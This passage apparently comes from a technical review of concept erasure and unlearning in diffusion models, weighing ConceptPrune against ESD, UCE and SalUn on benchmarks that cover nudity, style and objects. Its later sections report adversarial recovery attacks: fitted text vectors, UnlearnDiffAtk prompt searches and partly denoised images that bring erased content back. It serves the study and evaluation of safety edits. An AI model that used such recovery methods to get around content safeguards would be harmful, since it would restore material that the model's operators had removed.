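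Small objects raise a different problem, because the norm covers the whole image. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 everywhere in an image of a park, and adding a parachute raises it to 2 at the 5% of positions the parachute covers. The neuron's norm rises by only about 7%. This increase satisfies the second condition but does little to lift the neuron's weights into the top 2%.

Taking the union across steps makes the comparison even more lenient, because a neuron needs to pass at only one step. If a neuron doesn't respond to the concept, chance differences between the two sets of pictures will still push its norm slightly up or down, so it has about an even chance of passing at any one step. If ten steps were independent, 99.9% of such neurons would pass at least once. The real share is surely lower, because neighbouring steps work on similar latents. Chavhan and colleagues varied the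 layer, $k$ and the number of steps, but did not report a run without the second condition, which would have measured how much the reference prompts contribute.

In the gender experiment, Chavhan and colleagues looked for "male" weights by using men as the target and women as the reference, then swapped the two to find "female" weights. At any one step, the two sets of weights can't overlap, whatever the prompts are about, because $n^*_j$ can't be both larger and smaller than $n_j$. The lack of overlap therefore does little to support their description of the result as a distinct set of gender-specific neurons. The better evidence is that, across 35 professions, removing the weights for one gender changed the apparent gender of the person in 87% of cases, as judged by CLIP. Many of the failures involved professions with a strong gender bias, such as carpenter and secretary, and in some failures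 the person disappeared from the picture.

### How many weights ConceptPrune cuts

Chavhan and colleagues report that skilled weights make up 1% to 3% of the second feed-forward matrices. If ten masks each selected a different 2% of a row, their union would cover 20%. The reported union is much smaller, so either few candidates meet the second condition, the masks mostly select the same weights, or both. If the masks didn't overlap, at most 15% of the candidates could meet the condition. If half met it, each mask would hold 1% of the weights, and the masks would have to overlap heavily to keep their union within 3%.

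Heavy overlap between steps is likely, because a weight's size is the same at every step and large weights will keep reaching the top of their row. If the same 2% of weights ranked highest at every step, and nearly all of them exceeded their reference score at least once, the union would again be about 2%, even though the reference prompts had filtered out almost nothing. The low density alone therefore doesn't show that the comparison is highly selective.

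It is also unclear what the density covers. Chavhan and colleagues define it on the mask for a single step, which contains at most $k$% of the weights. Since $k$ is 2% for styles and objects and 1% for nudity, a density between 2% and 3% would be possible only for the union of the masks from several steps.

The claim that ConceptPrune removes about 0.12% of the model fits a density of 2%. The 16 second matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 hold about 50 million weights, or 6% of the U-Net's 860 million. Cutting 2% of them removes about a million weights, or 0.12% of the U-Net, while cutting 3% would remove 0.17%.

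ConceptPrune changed a similar share of weights in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps per image. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper, reports that it changed 6.41 million weights, or 0.25% of the U-Net. SDXL-Turbo has many more feed-forward layers, so this is about 1.6% of the weights in their second matrices.

### Nudity

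Chavhan and colleagues generated images from the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the images in which a detector found nudity. The count fell from 796 for the unedited model to 47 after pruning, a drop of 94.1%. By their figures, ESD reduced it by 88% and UCE by 85.6%. They tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their starting count of 796 is the same as the one Gandikota and colleagues had reported for version 1.4, so they may have taken it from that earlier paper.

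A later test with a newly measured baseline produced almost the same reduction. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran ConceptPrune and their own method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted exposed body parts instead of images. Their method compares prompts in much the same way as ConceptPrune but replaces activations during generation instead of zeroing weights.

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID on everyday captions | CLIP similarity on everyday captions |
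|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 665 | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| UCE | 182 | 17.52 | 31.35 |
| ESD | 123 | 18.23 | 31.03 |
| ConceptPrune | 33 | 17.50 | 30.32 |
| ActErase | 6 | 16.65 | 30.42 |

ConceptPrune cut nudity detections by 95%. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 313 to 12, so the drop wasn't only in detections of armpits and feet. Image quality hardly changed, but the pictures followed their captions slightly less well. These results are good evidence that the model needs the pruned weights, as a group, to produce nudity in response to ordinary prompts.

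But the I2P set is a fairly easy test, because the unedited model produces nudity for only about one prompt in six. Xiahou and colleagues used 250 prompts from EvalIGMU, a benchmark designed for testing erasure. Unedited SDXL-Turbo produced nudity about 90% of the time with these prompts. When they pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ConceptPrune and gave it the same prompts, their detector still found nudity in 30% of images, compared with 23% for ESD and 19% for UCE.

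### Artistic styles

Chavhan and colleagues tested style removal with 50 prompts for each of five painters: Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí. Each prompt gave a painting's title followed by the painter's name. They measured CLIP similarity between image and prompt, where lower is better, and counted how often the edited model's image matched the prompt less well than the original model's did.

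| Method | Matched less well than original (%) | Similarity to style prompt | CLIP similarity on everyday captions | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 42.1 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| ESD | 49.2 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 44.0 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| MACE | 85.4 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 86.9 | 27.1 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 94.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 16.9 |

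MACE combines edits to cross-attention with small trained add-ons to the weights, and Selective Amnesia retrains the whole U-Net with a technique from continual learning. Of the methods in this table, ConceptPrune had the best removal scores but the worst scores on everyday captions. Selective Amnesia reached nearly the same similarity with almost no loss of quality, but it requires lengthy training, while ConceptPrune needs only a few dozen generated images per style.

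Similarity to the prompt is a poor measure of whether a style is gone, because these prompts also describe what the painting shows. If an edited model failed to draw the stars in a prompt for *The Starry Night*, its score would improve even if the brushwork stayed the same. Sun, Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a classifier trained to recognise styles. Van Gogh was its top prediction for 80% of the unedited model's images and none of ConceptPrune's. He was among its top five predictions for 96% of the unedited model's images, 18% of ConceptPrune's, 30% of UCE's and 78% of ESD's.

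The classifier still put Picasso in its top five for 48% of images after pruning, down from 100%, so pruning worked less well for him. Leonardo was a poor test because the classifier never ranked him first, even for the unedited model's images. FID stayed within about one point of the unedited model's for all three painters, so pruning a style harmed everyday pictures less here than in the original tests.

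### Single objects

Chavhan and colleagues erased the ten Imagenette classes one at a time and classified 500 images per class. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this test because they took the other methods' results from papers that had used that version.

| Method | Erased-class accuracy (%) | Preserved-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.5 | 66.9 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4.1 | 77.5 |
| UCE | 2.7 | 80.2 |
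| ConceptPrune | 1.7 | 85.9 |

ConceptPrune reduced recognition to zero for six of the ten classes. Parachutes (7%) and churches (6%) were the hardest to remove. On average, it outperformed UCE on erasure by one percentage point.

The preserved-class figure of 85.9% is hard to accept. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised 78.2% of the unedited model's images, so the higher figure would mean that pruning one class made the other nine easier to recognise. Different generation settings are a simpler explanation, though pruning could conceivably have that effect. If the settings differed, the comparison with the copied results is also unreliable.

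The preserved-class figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the May 2024 preprint, Chavhan and colleagues reported an average of 80.4%, with the same $k$ and number of steps. The figure for the model without chain saws later rose from 77.8% to 91.5%, while the figure for the model without English springers fell from 93.7% to 80.1%. The switch to version 1.4 may explain some of these changes. Chavhan and colleagues also warn in their code's instructions that results may change with the version of the software library that runs the model.

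Sun, Zhong and colleagues repeated the test for four of the classes on version 1.5.

| Erased class | Erased-class accuracy, original paper (%) | Erased-class accuracy, re-run (%) | Preserved-class accuracy, original paper (%) | Preserved-class accuracy, re-run (%) | FID, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 6.0 | 13.7 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 24.55 |
| Tench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 18.22 |
| French horn | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88.2 | 72.8 | 21.19 |
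| Garbage truck | 0.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 64.7 | 28.33 |

In the re-run, ConceptPrune still erased the targets well, but preserved-class accuracy was 15 to 21 points lower than in the original paper. ESD preserved the other classes better in all four cases, with accuracies between 85% and 93%, but erased the targets much less thoroughly. ConceptPrune's FID also rose above the unedited model's 17.00 in every case. Oddly, the re-run reports perfect or nearly perfect preservation for a method called AdaVD in three cases where AdaVD's FID on everyday captions was above 160. Even so, ConceptPrune's FID scores support the conclusion that removing objects damaged the model more than Chavhan and colleagues' tests had suggested.

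With the EvalIGMU prompts, the erasure itself was weak. After Xiahou and colleagues pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4, their detector still found churches in 72% of the images and parachutes in 74%, compared with 38% to 42% for both ESD and UCE. The choice of classifier may explain part of the disagreement with the other tests, which used an ImageNet classifier that chooses one label from 1,000. If it labels a damaged church as some other building, the church counts as erased. The prompts also differ, and Xiahou and colleagues don't list the values of $k$ they used.

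### Several objects at once

To erase several objects, ConceptPrune makes a mask for each one and zeroes every weight that appears in any mask. After this edit, the classifier recognised 7% of images of the erased classes, compared with 4% for UCE, so UCE was better at erasing them. Image quality was about the same (FID was 17.5 for ConceptPrune and 17.7 for UCE), but UCE's images matched their captions better (CLIP similarity was 31.0, against 29.9 for ConceptPrune). These figures don't support Chavhan and colleagues' conclusion that ConceptPrune is better at preserving everything else.

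The union of the masks can only grow as concepts are added. If erasing each object zeroes 2% of the weights in the second matrices and the masks don't overlap, erasing ten objects zeroes 20% and erasing fifty zeroes all of them. Overlap would slow the growth, but the shared weights would serve more than one object. Chavhan and colleagues acknowledge that erasing a very large number of objects may lower image quality. Deng and colleagues designed Forget-It-All's rule for sparing shared weights to avoid this kind of damage.

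### Which layer to prune

Chavhan and colleagues chose the second feed-forward matrix after trying the same procedure elsewhere in the model. The table first gives nudity reduction, where higher is better. It then gives similarity to the style prompt for two painters and accuracy on erased tench, where lower is better for both.

| Matrix pruned | Nudity reduction (%) | Monet similarity | Dalí similarity | Tench recognised (%) |
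|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward | 94.1 | 23.6 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| First feed-forward | 67.8 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
| Cross-attention values | 46.2 | 30.3 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| Text encoder, second feed-forward | 9.1 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 39.0 |

Pruning the second feed-forward matrix worked best in every case except Dalí's style, which responded more to pruning the value matrices. Pruning the text encoder removed English springers almost completely, with only 1% still recognised, but accuracy on the classes meant to be preserved fell to 42.3%. Pruning the cross-attention keys distorted objects and textures so visibly that Chavhan and colleagues reported no scores for it.

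The same percentage removes very different numbers of weights from different matrices. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first feed-forward matrices are twice as large as the second ones, so an equal share removes twice as many weights from them. This makes the second matrices' advantage more convincing. The value matrices together hold only about 10 million weights, so an equal share removes about a fifth as many as in the second feed-forward matrices. A larger $k$ for the value matrices might have narrowed the performance gap. The ablation also lists $k$ as 2% throughout, including for nudity, but the paper elsewhere attributes the same 94.1% result to a $k$ of 1%.

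Chavhan and colleagues also plotted the activation norms of the most active 1% of neurons for target and reference prompts. The two distributions had clearly different averages for the inputs to the second feed-forward matrix, but not for the other layers they examined. This explains why a score based on input norms works best there. The concept isn't necessarily stored there, though, because a layer can respond strongly to something that earlier layers have already computed.

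Sun, Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced activations instead of cutting weights. Intervening in the feed-forward layers left 6 exposed body parts on the I2P benchmark, while the same settings in cross-attention left 206. But Yang and colleagues used an erasing loss to learn which weights to cut, and suppressed Van Gogh's style by cutting far fewer, mostly in the value matrices. The best layer to cut evidently depends on how a method selects the weights, so the ablation is weak evidence about where the model stores a concept.

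### How many weights per row, and how many steps

Chavhan and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 0.5% to 5% for each concept to find the best compromise between removal and quality. For Van Gogh, they plotted similarity to the style prompts against similarity to everyday captions. Larger values removed more of the style but made the model follow everyday captions less closely, and 2% or 2.5% gave a good balance. They used 2% for all five painters and all ten objects, so the method doesn't seem to need a different setting for every new style or object. But they chose $k$ using the same kinds of measures they reported as results, so those results may be slightly optimistic.

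The ConceptPrune researchers chose the number of steps by eye. For a Van Gogh painting and a parachute in a park, they generated images with masks from the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on up to 15. With too few steps, parts of the concept remained. With more than ten steps, the images visibly deteriorated.

Chavhan and colleagues attribute this to style, colour and object shape forming early in denoising. Xiahou and colleagues likewise found that an edit based on early steps carried through to the final image, which they attribute to early steps fixing the layout of the scene. But adding steps also adds weights to the union, so the number of steps also affects how many weights ConceptPrune zeroes. Images might deteriorate when more than ten steps are used because the later masks select the wrong weights, or because the union becomes too large. Using ten late steps instead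 of the first ten, while zeroing the same number of weights, would help separate these explanations. Chavhan and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Results on larger models

Chavhan and colleagues also pruned the five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL. On version 2.0, ConceptPrune's images were less similar to the style prompts than UCE's for every painter, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. On SDXL, ConceptPrune did better for every painter except Dalí, where UCE scored 28.4 against 29.0. These tests included no measure of image quality and no scores for the unedited models.

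When Xiahou and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on SDXL, the main problem was image quality. They used FID to compare the edited and unedited models' images of things other than the erased concept. They used far fewer images than the usual test, so the values are comparable only within the table.

| Method on SDXL | Nudity detected (%) | Van Gogh detected (%) | Church detected (%) | Parachute detected (%) | Average FID |
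|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 38.4 | 7.2 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| UCE | 48.4 | 7.6 | 98.0 | 66.0 | 96.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.0 | 6.4 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 197.3 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 0.8 | 6.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 |

ConceptPrune removed more than ESD or UCE did, but its FID was more than twice as high as either's, reaching 259 after the nudity edit. A badly damaged model may fail to draw nudity because it can't draw people at all, so the zero in the first column is weak evidence of a targeted edit. Concept Acupuncturist, which retrains a single cross-attention block, removed almost as much nudity with far less damage.

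On SDXL-Turbo, with four steps per image, ConceptPrune left the concept in 55% of images on average across the same four concepts. It still did better than UCE (68%) and ESD (72%), and its FID of 37.4 was close to ESD's. The settings chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rely on the first ten of 50 steps, so they can't be used unchanged on a model that finishes in four.

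## Whether the selected weights serve only the erased concept

ConceptPrune produced poor images on SDXL, which suggests that the weights it zeroes also help to draw other things. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ConceptPrune paper tried to show that a concept's weights are separate from those for the rest of the picture.

### Removing the style or the object

As a control, Chavhan and colleagues reversed ConceptPrune's comparison and zeroed the high-scoring weights that scored higher on the reference prompts than on the concept prompts. In their sample pictures, normal pruning removed Van Gogh's style and left the object, while reversed pruning destroyed the object and kept the style.

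The reversed cut makes the evidence stronger than the normal cut alone, because it should also have damaged style if style were simply the most fragile part of a picture. But Chavhan and colleagues show only a few pictures and give no scores. The experiment also can't show whether the weights serve Van Gogh's brushwork alone or Monet's as well, because the reference prompts name no other painter.

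The gender experiment had an 87% success rate, and the images usually still contained a person. This suggests that the model can stop generating one gender and still generate people. However, CLIP judged only the person's gender, so the 87% doesn't measure damage to the rest of the image.

### How several concepts can share a weight

A network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons if each concept activates a combination of neurons. Suppose three neurons feed one output unit through weights of 1, and each active neuron sends a signal of 1.

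| Concept | Active neurons | Output before the edit | First two weights zeroed | Third weight also doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monet | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Church | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No neuron here responds only to Van Gogh, although the combination of neurons that responds to him is unique. Removing his signal requires zeroing the first two weights, which halves the signals for Monet and the cat, so zeroing weights cannot remove Van Gogh without changing other concepts. Doubling the third weight restores the signals for Monet and the cat but also doubles the signal for churches.

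A network can represent many more concepts if they share neurons. The smallest matrix that ConceptPrune prunes has 1,280 input neurons, enough for 1,280 concepts with one neuron each, but those neurons form 818,560 possible pairs. Overlapping pairs interfere with each other, so a network can't use them all, but it can benefit from using some.

ConceptPrune only removes weights, so the damage to other concepts depends on how much they overlap with the target. Silencing whole neurons has the same problem, and Yang and colleagues found that it raised FID. UCE and SalUn can compensate because they also adjust other weights to preserve a chosen set of concepts. Concepts outside that set, such as the church in the table, don't have this protection.

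### Dog breeds and neighbouring painters

If concepts share weights, erasing one should do the most damage to those most like it. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, a few related dog breeds disappeared too. They list this among the method's limitations but don't say how many breeds they checked. Their main test couldn't have revealed the problem, because the other nine Imagenette classes include no dogs.

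Chavhan and colleagues also erased Van Gogh's style and measured how well the model's images matched prompts for four other painters. Higher scores mean closer matches. AC stands for Ablating Concepts, the fine-tuning method that replaces a concept with a broader one.

| Painter | UCE | AC | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 32.4 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Dalí | 30.3 | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Picasso | 28.8 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
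| Leonardo da Vinci | 29.8 | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Average | 30.3 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

On average, ConceptPrune did about as well as UCE. It had the best scores for Dalí and Picasso but the worst for Monet, whose style is probably the closest of the four to Van Gogh's. AC's developers had already found that removing Van Gogh can also remove Monet. The differences are small, and without scores for the unedited model, the table can't show how much the edit harmed each painter's style, but removing weights that Van Gogh's and Monet's styles share would produce this pattern.

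### A replication with an unedited baseline

Similarly, Chavhan and colleagues gave no preserved-class accuracy for the unedited model in the original object tests. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) supplied that figure in *Roots Beneath the Cut*. They followed ConceptPrune's settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, erased 12 ImageNet classes one at a time, and labelled 500 images per class with the same type of classifier. On average, preserved-class accuracy fell from 93% to 80%.

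Only six of the 12 classes also appear in the original paper. The others, such as school bus and starfish, are not in Imagenette.

| Erased class | Preserved-class accuracy, unedited (%) | After pruning, replication (%) | After pruning, original paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 94 | 78 | 82.8 |
| Golf ball | 93 | 88 | 87.8 |
| Gas pump | 94 | 81 | 83.0 |
| Parachute | 93 | 74 | 80.6 |
| Chain saw | 95 | 82 | 91.5 |
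| French horn | 92 | 81 | 88.2 |
| Average of the six | 93.5 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The two papers used different model versions and different sets of preserved classes, so the five-point gap between the last two columns means little. The fall from the unedited model is more important. It occurred for all 12 classes, from 5 points for golf balls to 19 for parachutes, and few of these classes have much in common, so it wasn't limited to closely related ones. When Zhang and colleagues put estimated values back into the zeroed positions, preserved-class accuracy rose to 91%, so the weights in those positions had helped generate the other classes.

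ConceptPrune tends to select large weights, which may partly explain the 13-point loss, since many of those weights could be generally important. Removing a million weights at random would show how much of the loss comes from this selection and how much from removing that many weights at all.

Zhang and colleagues also found that erasing styles did more damage. In their tests, FID on everyday captions rose from 18.4 for the unedited model to between 20.2 and 21.0 after pruning for four painters, and to 25.4 for Monet. *ActErase* reported FID within about one point of the unedited model's.

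### SalUn on a benchmark for side effects

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) is a benchmark designed to measure side effects as well as erasure. Its prompts combine an object with a painting style, such as a dog in the style of Monet, so testers can erase one concept and check the others in many combinations. A classifier then gives three scores:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images requested with the erased concept in which the classifier doesn't recognise it.
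- In-domain retain accuracy covers other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining objects after the removal of one object.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy covers the other kind, such as styles after the removal of an object.

Published results are averages over 50 styles and 20 objects, erased one at a time. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports these scores for erasing objects.

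| Method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | Other objects retained (%) | Styles retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| Scissorhands | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| G-SAE + PER | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

UCE and ESD erased the most among the older methods but badly damaged everything else. UCE had done much better on Imagenette. *UnlearnCanvas* concluded that keeping unrelated concepts is harder than removing the target. SalUn had the best average of the older methods, 94.3%. The last method in the table, which changes internal features found by a separate network, averaged only about one point more. The table has no results for ConceptPrune.

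Much of SalUn's apparent selectivity seems to come from its retraining data rather than its choice of weights. SalUn retrains on examples of the concepts to keep, and *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) tested it on concepts outside those examples. SalUn again had the best overall accuracy on the benchmark, 92.8% across styles and objects, but it preserved concepts poorly when they weren't in its retraining data. After it had erased Monet's style, it also failed to draw certain objects when the prompt named Monet, though it should have drawn them in some other style.

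Tests on image classifiers support this reading. Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn's masks for different classes overlap slightly more than random masks do. They also computed a mask from the images to keep, and it overlapped with the class masks just as much as they overlapped with each other. This extra overlap is therefore hardly specific to any class, and probably consists of weights with large gradients on almost any image.

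An edited model can also score well on the benchmark without behaving like a model that never learned the style. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared edited models with models trained without the style. When prompted for a Monet, the models trained without his style produced a broad mixture of red and blue watercolours, and they produced different styles for Picasso and Van Gogh. ESD, which does well on unlearning accuracy, produced images with almost no style. The classifier counts both results as successes because neither looks like Monet.

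### A dispute over memorised images

Memorised images are a clearer test of whether a few weights can store knowledge. Given certain captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the original picture almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. Each target is a single picture, so researchers can check directly whether the model still copies it.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the value layers of cross-attention for the neurons behind each copy. They began with neurons whose activations were unusually high or low for the caption, and silenced more and more of these until the first denoising step no longer followed the same path from every starting noise. Then they switched the neurons back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time, and selected only those whose return brought the copying back.

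For exact copies, the search found a median of four neurons per image, and just one for 28 captions. Silencing these neurons reduced the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. This is strong evidence that a few specific neurons are necessary for copying an image from its caption. Partial copies, such as those with a fixed layout but varying details, tended to involve more neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more.

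But not all the neurons were specific to one image. Two neurons in a single layer accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies, and Hintersdorf and colleagues linked one to drawing people and the other to podcast covers. Silencing up to 750 of the neurons barely changed FID, but FID can easily miss damage to a narrow group of images.

Chavhan also worked on *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), which applied Wanda's score to the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Different subsets of its 500 memorised captions picked out very similar weights. This suggests that memorised images depend on a small common set of weights, but it also means those weights aren't specific to any one image.

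*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that memorisation is local. All five researchers who wrote *Finding NeMo* also worked on this later paper. It pruned the model with each method and replaced the captions with text vectors fitted to the memorised pictures. It counted an image as copied if at least one of ten attempts closely matched the original.

| Test | Copied from the caption (%) | Copied from a fitted text vector (%) |
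|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| After Wanda pruning | 0 | 72 |
| Images the model had not memorised | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a control using pictures the model hadn't memorised. Fitting a text vector for the same number of steps didn't make the model copy them, so the copies of memorised pictures must have come from information still in the pruned model. Making it reproduce an arbitrary picture reliably took over ten times as many steps. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar, with 100% copied after NeMo and 53% after Wanda pruning.

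Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for signs of locality in the unpruned model. They fitted 100 text vectors to one memorised image from random starting points. All 100 produced the image, but they ended up further apart than they had started. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda examine, the activations they caused differed about as much as those for 100 different memorised captions. Each method often selected different weights for two of these vectors, even though both produced the same image.

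The overlap in selected weights is weaker evidence against locality than it appears. For each pair of selections, Kowalczuk and colleagues divided the number of weights selected both times by the number selected at least once. With Wanda, the score was below 0.6 in most layers, which they treat as low. But two random selections of 1% of the weights would score only about 0.005, so a score anywhere near 0.6 means that the selections share many weights. It is more telling that selections for different memorised images overlapped about as much as selections for different vectors for the same image. This fits the earlier finding of a common set of weights, and it is stronger evidence against weights specific to one image than against locality.

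The attempts to remove the images completely are harder to reconcile with locality. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% removed them but seriously damaged the model's other images. Repeating NeMo's search on newly fitted vectors and silencing more neurons each time didn't work. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success fine-tuning the whole model to draw similar but non-identical pictures in response to such vectors. Fitted vectors could then recover only 2% of the images, and FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61.

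In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and colleagues had already written that the neurons they found trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net then carry out. The two sets of results agree if a few neurons connect a caption to its picture while the information needed to draw the picture is stored elsewhere. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one picture of a car is a different task from removing all cars, so their results don't transfer directly to concept erasure. But a concept covers far more varied images, so there is little reason to expect it to occupy fewer weights than a single picture.

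### Locating knowledge in language models

Researchers have tried similar selection methods on language models. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) used selective pruning for unlearning, and Wei and colleagues (2024) used pruning scores to look for the regions that make a safety-trained model refuse harmful requests. But doubts about using a location to guide an edit go back to at least 2023. That year, Hase, Bansal and colleagues changed facts in a language model by editing weights outside the places where existing methods had located those facts (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*).

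In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues compared located weights with random ones. They tried to make two language models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They selected weights in units, each consisting of all the outgoing weights of one feed-forward neuron. These weights lie in the same kind of matrix that ConceptPrune prunes. Each of three localisation methods chose 10% of the units for retraining. They scored the balance between forgetting and retention over the whole training run, with higher scores being better. Random units scored 0.529 on one model and 0.582 on the other, while the best localisation methods scored 0.525 and 0.542.

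The localisation methods might have chosen the wrong units, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model on the facts to keep, then taught it the remaining facts while updating only a random 10% of the units. They then tried to remove those facts by retraining either the same units or a different 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, none of the 16 differences between these choices was statistically significant. With only five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from retraining the same units, but it should have detected a large one.

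Knowing the true weights did help in LACUNA, but there Boglioni and colleagues tested whether further training would bring the facts back, while Lee and colleagues measured only what the models revealed after unlearning. Lee and colleagues' comparison was fairer because they changed only the location. In LACUNA, the method that received the true weights also used a different training loss from the methods it beat, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. Running LACUNA's relearning test on Lee and colleagues' paired models would help settle the disagreement.

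How the weights are located may matter too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that robustness varied widely with the method used to choose which components to retrain. An earlier workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reported that choosing components by their role in recalling facts made unlearning more robust and caused fewer side effects than retraining without localisation. ConceptPrune and SalUn don't identify a weight's role in this way.

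Similar facts are hard to separate in language models, just as similar dog breeds are in image generators. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work in which attribution methods linked largely the same neurons to different memorised passages. In their own early tests, some unlearning methods did poorly when the facts to forget and the facts to keep were of the same type. They therefore always used different types, for example email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep. Even then, AlphaEdit, which edits selected feed-forward layers, removed both almost equally at stronger settings.

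## Whether the concept returns when the input changes

Even a well-targeted edit may only stop the model from generating a concept when the prompt names it. Researchers therefore try other inputs to find out whether the concept is still in the model.

### What complete removal would require

Removal is complete if no input makes the edited model more likely to produce the concept than a model that never learned it would be. With further training, the edited model should also relearn the concept no faster than the other model learns it. The input includes the prompt, the text vectors computed from it, the starting noise, and any partly finished image the model has to complete.

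An erased model should be compared with one that never learned the concept, because a detailed input can itself contain the concept. Given most of a photograph of a church, a model that had learned only walls, windows and sky might fill in the rest quite well. Lu and colleagues set a stricter ideal, that the model should not generate the concept under any circumstances, but a model trained without churches could fail that test too.

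Many papers on erasure check only that the concept disappears when the prompt names it. Some also try published attack prompts, and some search for new prompts that make the edited model produce the concept again. All of these tests use only text as input.

### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

When prompted for a dog, a model edited to erase dogs usually produces a coherent picture of something else. Lu and colleagues point out that this is poor evidence of forgetting, because diffusion models also produce coherent pictures from strings of random letters. They distinguish two ways an edit could produce this result. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers generation, and the model's knowledge of dogs may be intact. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers generation, but the edit has made pictures of dogs so unlikely that the model produces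 something similar instead.

To tell these apart, they tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. They did not test SalUn, learned pruning masks or ConceptPrune. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they included:

- RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit on text vectors that bring the concept back
- Task Vector, which trains a model to draw the concept more often and then applies the opposite change
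- STEREO, which searches for attack prompts and trains against them
- gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the concept's images

The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which covers unrelated concepts.

| Method | Plain prompt | Fitted text vector | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
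|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Fitting a text vector and running UnlearnDiffAtk are both ways to search for a text input that brings the concept back. The fitted vector can take any value, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk can use only real tokens. The fitted vector brought the concept back in 58.2% of RECE's images, although RECE looks robust against UnlearnDiffAtk, which had a 7.2% success rate.

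A second set of tests gives the edited model visual context. For the "unfinished picture" column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. STEREO, which had resisted both text searches, produced the concept in 21.2% of images. Some recovery is expected because the unfinished picture contains information from the original model. But that can't explain all of STEREO's recovery, since the gradient-ascent model received the same kind of start and produced the concept in only 3.2% of images.

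Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every edited model, compared with 78% for the unedited one. Those figures are hard to use because the classifier was applied to the whole image, including the unmasked part. CLIP similarity inside the gap is more informative, and was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The Task Vector model, which had resisted the fitted text vectors, still produced recognisable pieces of *The Starry Night*.

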